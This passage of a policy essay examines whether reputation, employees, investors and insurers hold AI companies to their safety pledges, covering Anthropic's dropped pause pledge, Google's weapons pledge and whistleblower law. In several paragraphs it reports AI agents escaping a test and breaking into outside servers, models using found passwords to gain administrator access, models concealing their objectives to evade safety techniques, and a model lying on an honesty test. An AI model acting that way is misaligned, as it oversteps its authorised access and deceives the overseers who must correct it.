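Klein and Leffler had ordinary products in mind, such as appliances with quiet motors. Someone who buys a noisy one can hear that the seller lied. But a safety pledge mostly protects people who are not the company's customers. If a company skips a test it promised to run, its customers may get the new model sooner and notice no other difference.

Customers can punish a breach only if they can recognise one, so the pledge has to be specific. The White House commitments of 2023 were often vague. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year later, found that the bounties Google, Microsoft and Meta offered for reporting weaknesses left out jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies, said the wording was so vague that even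 a bounty with many such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment."

A numerical limit makes a pledge clearer, but a company can still dispute when it applies. In August 2025 xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit, so the pledge may have had some influence on the company.

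OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Mowshowitz and former OpenAI employee Steven Adler concluded that it was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

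Outsiders also have to be able to see the breach. That same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, but later added that Google had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation.

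Gallagher infers that the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. This is plausible, but only Google knows which model was running. A customer who wanted to punish Google would first have had to connect a test score, a clause in a framework and the timing of two releases.

Finally, an angry customer needs a better supplier to switch to. A bank that chose Anthropic for its caution has no obvious alternative if Anthropic becomes less cautious, because Anthropic's rivals had promised less. Gallagher calls Anthropic's old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. Klein and Leffler write that when buyers cannot tell which seller let them down, they trust the whole industry less. The company that broke its word then shares the damage with its competitors.

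### Whose opinion matters

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to crypto.news (2026), so their opinion matters most to the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first has reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a company that installs an AI system does not want it to leak customer records or insult people.

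Those buyers may not care whether Anthropic would stop training a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. No published study appears to have measured how much such a pledge affects a business's choice of AI supplier. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps the data of people who use its Fable model. If he is right, the slowdown is a hint that business customers do react when they are unhappy, but to things that affect them directly. Reputation would then protect a promise about customers' data much better than a promise to pause training.

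There is even less evidence on whether consumers choose a chatbot by its maker's safety record. They can switch more easily than a company that has built software around one model, but they have less reason to read a safety framework. A company that talks about safety may put some of them off. Fortune suggests that Amodei's constant warnings about the dangers of AI may be part of his company's problem.

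Government officials are customers too, and they can punish a company for being too careful. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also told investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). With buyers like these, *m* can be negative, because the company loses business by keeping to its rules.

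### Who does the watching

Few customers will compare two versions of a safety framework, so they depend on the few people who do. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which logs changes to the large AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its staff also question the companies directly, and Google gave its two answers about Deep Think in response to their questions.

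Others publish scorecards. The Midas Project (2025) released a tracker of the Seoul commitments in February 2025 and found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of their promise. Stein-Perlman has assessed companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, where anyone can find the companies' frameworks and see when they were last updated.

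These groups work mostly from what the companies publish. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when a company says it has tested its models thoroughly, "we don't actually know the results." Anthropic's current policy goes a little further than most, with a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its main procedures. But as Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports.

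Watchers can therefore catch an edited page within days, but they may never learn about a skipped test. For a company that wants to avoid bad publicity, rewriting its pledge is riskier than quietly breaking it. Watchers also can't punish anyone. In the earlier comparison, they raise *p*, the chance that someone notices, but *L*, the company's loss when someone does, depends on how everyone else reacts.

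### After Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

The best test so far began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company itself announced that it had removed its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, saying the promise made little sense unless competitors matched it.

Newspapers reported the revision as a retreat. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments," which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers oversimplified but not wrong. He objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted out. When a critic once complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic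 would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

For Mowshowitz this was the second such disappointment. Many people had earlier understood Anthropic to be promising not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions on that basis. Anthropic then built some of the most capable models in the world, and people were told it had never made that promise. He now reads the company's policy as containing "no commitments, only statements of intent."

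The pause pledge always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the company than Mowshowitz is, still blame it for not correcting people who thought the pledge was binding.

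Williams and Freund defend the revision as better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed this would only let less careful companies take the lead. It could have kept the pledge and used the way out when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to play down the extra danger from its own models. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the pledge, say why, and offer something else, such as regular public reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz agrees that breaking a commitment openly now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later, and Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable.

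This is a good argument for being honest about a promise one will not keep, but a weaker one for excusing the company. Anthropic had enjoyed the trust that came with its pledge for more than two years, and it gave the pledge up before ever having to pause because of it. If critics forgave every revision that came with a frank explanation, any company could do the same. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for its candour but still trusts it less, so a company that revises its pledge openly still loses some trust.

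The revision also makes releasing a dangerous model less risky for Anthropic's reputation. Williams and Freund observe that such a release would have drawn heavy public scrutiny under the old policy, and perhaps the attention of regulators. Under the new one, Anthropic can publish a report admitting that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and they do not expect the same outcry.

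The criticism has had no visible effect on Anthropic's sales. The programmer Willison (2026) has collected the company's statements of its "run-rate" revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic (2026) gave another figure when it announced a funding round in May.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Company valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | | Willison |
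| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | Willison; crypto.news |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | | Willison |
| 28 May 2026 | over $47 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than doubled in the eight weeks around the revision. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with the company rose from 500 to more than 1,000 in about the same period, according to crypto.news. Raising money was no harder. The company raised $30 billion twelve days before it dropped the pledge and $65 billion three months afterwards. Even in the disappointing third quarter, it brought in $16.8 billion, 45% more than the quarter before.

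These figures rule out a collapse in customer trust, but the revision may still have lost Anthropic some business. No study isolates its effect. If it drove away 5% of the company's business, April's run-rate revenue of $30 billion would otherwise have been about $31.6 billion, and nobody outside the company would have noticed the difference of $1.6 billion a year.

Comparing sales before and after February would not show whether the revision hurt Anthropic's business, because other events may also have affected sales. The company's dispute with the Pentagon began in the same month. It put some government business at risk, but it also showed Anthropic standing by a principle despite that risk, and Mowshowitz credits the company for this in the same article where he criticises the revision. In April, news came that Mythos was too good at hacking to release, which may have impressed business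 customers more than any change in policy worried them.

Anthropic's standing has suffered more visibly among people who worry about AI safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the movement that had helped to create it. The dropped pledge is unlikely to be the only reason. These allies account for very little of Anthropic's sales, so the company could lose the goodwill of nearly all of them without any visible effect on its revenue.

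## Pressure from employees and the competition for talent

Customers rarely see whether an AI company keeps a safety pledge, but some of its employees do. They know whether the company ran a test before a release and how well it guards its model weights. They are also hard to replace. Only a fairly small group of people have the experience to train and improve frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

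A new president replaces the officials who deal with AI companies, but not the companies' researchers. Researchers who care about a pledge can argue for it at work, protest in public, report a breach or join a competitor. These actions raise both *p* and *L* in the earlier comparison of costs. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that authorities depend more on employees' disclosures when an industry is under-regulated.

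Some researchers also chose their employer partly for its principles. No published survey appears to show how many did so because of a particular pledge.

### Google's weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military contracts involving AI.

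Days later Google published a set of AI principles that gave the protesters a written pledge on what they most objected to. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." It also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

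The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, over five times as long as Biden's Order 14110. It survived the change of president in 2021, but Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025, 15 days after Trump returned to office, as AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) describes. Two Google executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The timing suggests that the new administration mattered, although Google did not say so.

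In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." More than 580 employees had signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) says the two sides signed while researchers were still protesting. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

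*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why employee protest worked at Google in 2018 but failed in 2026. Layoffs had made tech workers less secure. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, and that the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total.

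Refusing had also become harder. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. Classified work also takes away employees' main advantage over outsiders, their ability to see what the company does. The protesters warned that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in HR Grapevine, 2026).

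Google may have kept to some of its old weapons pledge even after deleting it. The Next Web also reports that in February 2026, a year after the deletion, Google left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms following an internal ethics review. The pledge would probably have ruled that project out.

OpenAI's staff had a little more success with the company's Pentagon deal. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking both companies to resist military pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" terms, and at least one senior employee resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so his response cannot be attributed to staff pressure alone.

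### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

The most powerful employee protest at an AI company sought to reinstate a chief executive rather than to defend a safety rule. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* records that Altman was back within ten days.

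The threat worked because 97% of the staff had made it and had other jobs to go to. Hardly any dispute over a safety framework could unite so many people. The employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The employees complained in their letter that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The directors' job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, the staff had used their bargaining power to remove a check on the business.

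### The resignations of 2024 and the right to warn

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping this promise, so it took an insider to suggest that it was not. But OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

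That month Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. This was a clear win for the people who had spoken out, on a practice that was embarrassing to defend and easy to give up.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

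The letter contains four requests. Companies should stop using contracts or threatening employees' earned pay to prevent criticism about risks. They should set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets. And they should not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

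The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Likewise, an employee who reports that a company has broken a voluntary pledge may not be reporting anything illegal. Revoking Order 14110 made this worse, because a company that hid its test results from the government was no longer breaking a federal rule. One of the signatories, Saunders (2024), repeated the case for protection in Senate testimony that September.

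### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026 many employees were asking the government for help instead of their employers for promises. On 28 July employees of the main AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

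The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or appeal to any company's safety framework. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Five months earlier, Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

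Managers and staff agreed this time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count suggesting that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The signatories were small minorities, but they included chief scientists and heads of safety. Evidently, many of the people best placed to judge a company's promise to slow down doubted that any company could keep such a promise on its own.

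In early September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of his warning while keeping their jobs. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which company chiefs added to by calling for a slowdown.

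Nolan attributes the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer partly to growing concern, but the companies also had to investigate why their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. In July, for example, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is hard to know how long either company would have paused if its employees alone had been worried.

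### Do researchers move because of safety policy?

If researchers preferred employers that kept strict pledges, a company that weakened its pledge would find it harder to hire and keep them. The figures for Anthropic fit this idea. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new employees were still at each company after two years. Zeki Data, whose figures appear in Nolan's article on DeepMind, tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies and compared arrivals with departures.

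| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way.

A high ratio of arrivals to departures partly reflects growth. Suppose that a company's staff grows by a share *g* in a year and that a share *q* of the original staff leaves. It must hire enough people to cover both, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is

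*r* = (*g* + *q*)/*q*, which gives *q* = *g*/(*r* − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Anthropic's *q* is then 152%/21, or about 7%, and OpenAI's is 97%/4.7, or about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages and may not match growth in 2025. But SignalFire's retention figures imply similar annual losses, about 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. Anthropic does seem to retain staff better than OpenAI, even after accounting for its faster growth.

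Neither dataset shows that safety policy is the reason. SignalFire credits Anthropic's autonomy, flexible working and open debate, along with its products' popularity among engineers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's huge pay offers in 2025 and said that employees were staying anyway. That suggests they wanted something besides immediate pay, but Anthropic's shares also gave them a strong financial reason to stay.

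DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in 2026, and Google dropped its weapons pledge during that period. But the current and former staff who spoke to Fortune blamed cash offers from competitors, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's researchers also cited stricter rules on publishing research. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but about 21% went to Meta, and few of those can have been looking for a stricter safety policy.

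Anthropic's own decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 would be a better test. Zeki's ratio of 22 covers the year before, so it can't show the effect. But Anthropic was still the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind over a period that included the six months after the change, and in June it recruited the Nobel laureate John Jumper. Dropping the pledge did not stop Anthropic from hiring. It may have driven away some safety researchers, but the loss of a few dozen people would not show up in overall figures.

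### Why employees may not defend a pledge

Employees who own shares lose money if a pledge lowers the company's value. If keeping the pledge cuts that value by 5%, someone with $5 million in shares loses $250,000. Employees also have a reason to stay quiet if they have shares they haven't yet earned, since they would usually lose them if they resigned or were dismissed. A stock market listing could weaken this financial tie by letting employees sell the shares they have earned. Some could then afford to leave on principle.

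When a company weakens a pledge, the employees who care most about it are often the first to leave, so the next proposal to weaken it meets less resistance. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation can lose its most demanding members just when it needs their criticism. Leike's departure drew attention to OpenAI's neglect of a promise, but the company also lost one of the employees with most reason to insist on it.

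Employees may also become easier to replace. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune about the Pentagon deal said that automation was shrinking the workforce and making it harder to organize the kind of protest that led Google to drop Maven. For the leading AI companies this is still mostly a prediction, since Zeki's figures show their research staff growing quickly. Automation might even strengthen the few people who know how to direct and check the AI's work. But once a company can automate most of a team's research, that team's resignation would do it much less harm.

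### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

California's SB 53 met some of the requests in the 2024 letter. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

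The law also requires companies to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employers must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send officers and directors quarterly summaries. Under the text enacted by the California Legislature, an employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees.

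These protections have large gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protection in SB 53* notes that they apply only to employment contracts under California law. All employees with such contracts are protected when they report a violation of SB 53, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The institute considers it unclear exactly who belongs to this group.

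The list of permitted recipients also leaves out journalists, the public and the independent expert body that the 2024 signatories wanted. An employee who reports a broken pledge is protected only if the breach also violates SB 53 or creates a catastrophic danger. That would probably cover a breach of the framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53, since the law requires the company to follow it, but it might not cover a breach of a separate voluntary policy.

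OpenAI's firing of three safety employees around the start of October 2026 shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

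OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and the three urge OpenAI to keep that promise. SB 53 would not obviously protect someone in Korbak's position, because METR is neither a government body nor part of the company.

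The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal bill, went to a Senate committee in May 2025. AIWI, which campaigns for the bill, says it would replace a mix of state laws and laws written for other industries. A president cannot revoke California's whistleblower protections by executive order, but Congress could override them. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups warned against an override in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025).

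## What investors and insurers expect

A company's investors and insurers don't change when a new president takes office. Outside investors, like employees with shares, lose money if a safety pledge holds the company back, but on a larger scale. They also stand to lose the most if a dangerous model leads to lawsuits, bans or lost customers. Insurers that have agreed to pay for such damage share the losses from a risky release but not the profits.

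### How investors influence a company

Investors in a private company have the most influence when it needs money. They can pay in instalments, reserve a veto over certain decisions or ask for a seat on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic's preferred shareholders, mostly the funds that had financed it, elected one of its seven directors until the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. An earlier version of the company's charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions. The list of those decisions is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included changes to safety policy.

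Shareholders in a listed company can also put proposals to a vote. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for that use. The proposal won about 37.5% of the vote. Most such proposals are advisory even when they pass, so they work mainly by embarrassing management.

A company that sells shares to the public must also disclose its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Managers must therefore write down what could go wrong, in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements. But the duty protects investors, so a prospectus needs to cover harm to other people only if that harm might cost the company money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the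 risks to everyone else.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Some of that length is probably defensive, since it is hard to sue a company for hiding a danger it described in detail.

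Many of the warnings concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's agents have deep access to customers' computer systems and can run for days. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that the company told investors that customers and users might sue over what a rogue agent does, and that the law on such claims is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company was also unsure how far its contracts would protect it.

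*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

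Anthropic also warned that its models might improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." If a pledge depends on a danger threshold, even a sincere company cannot reliably keep it without being able to tell whether a model has crossed that threshold.

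Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It also acknowledged that commercial goals and competitive pressure play a part in its safety decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). But Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company. But he also concludes that its main promise of restraint to the public, and so to the investors who bought its shares, is to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

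### What Anthropic's structure protects

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the directors delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, this status would help them defend the decision against shareholders who objected.

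The law does much less to make directors delay a release. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot use this law unless they own enough stock. In a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

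The company's other unusual feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees choose most of the directors. Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
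| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public investors have little direct power over Anthropic. The founders can decide ordinary shareholder proposals and fill the three board seats that the Trust does not, including the one preferred shareholders used to fill. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares would not dilute the founders' majority. Once most of the founders have left and their special votes have ended, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

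All this protects the company's leaders from investors, but it doesn't necessarily protect the company's pledges. Shareholders cannot force the founders to drop a costly promise, but shareholders who care about safety also cannot force them to keep one. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation with a Trust when it gave up its pause pledge in February 2026.

The Trust could in theory resist such a change. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to persuade or replace the directors to stop a release. In early October one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, according to loops. That left its appointees with half of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the power to break a tie. The trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks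 more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's trustee arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier had also seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

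OpenAI has a clearer rule about who decides. Under its framework, the chief executive or a substitute judges whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this power in a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, so it cannot change it as freely as it can change its framework. The committee would still have to choose to use it, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

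### The demand for growth

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock, but any such discount did not prevent a record sale.

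Investors paid for future growth, which makes the share price sensitive to anything that might slow the company down. In a standard simplified model, a company is worth

*V* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

Here *D* is next year's profit, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect profit to grow indefinitely. If *D* is $20 billion, *r* is 10% and *g* is 8%, the company is worth $20 billion/0.02, or $1 trillion. A pause that wiped out next year's profit but did no lasting damage would reduce that value by less than 2%. But if the pause convinced investors that rivals had taken the lead and that *g* would be 7% from then on, the value would fall to $667 billion, a loss of a third.

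These figures are invented, and they assume steady growth, which no company sustains forever. But they suggest why investors might tolerate a short delay and still punish a promise that would let competitors overtake the company. They also help explain why a conditional commitment is easier to sell to shareholders than a unilateral one.

Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. Mills puts its commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, slightly less than Mowshowitz's estimate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. If a safety pause cut sales, Anthropic would still owe many of these payments. But Mowshowitz found that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and its own part of the share sale brought in another $79 billion before fees. Anthropic can therefore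 afford a pause of some months better than most start-ups could.

Some investors have a reason to want restraint from every AI company. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market would lose far more from an AI disaster than it could gain from one company's lead. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. But such a fund would want rules for every company, and it cannot get them by voting at Anthropic.

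### How insurance could enforce a pledge

An insurer can write a company's safety promises into a contract. It might agree to cover harm from a model only if the company tests each version before release, limits access to the weights and lets an auditor check both. It could charge less for stronger controls and refuse to pay if the company lied about them. Insurance could therefore discourage a company from weakening its promises as well as from breaking them. The company can weaken its published framework whenever it likes, but it would still have to meet the policy's conditions until the insurer agreed to change them or the policy ran out.

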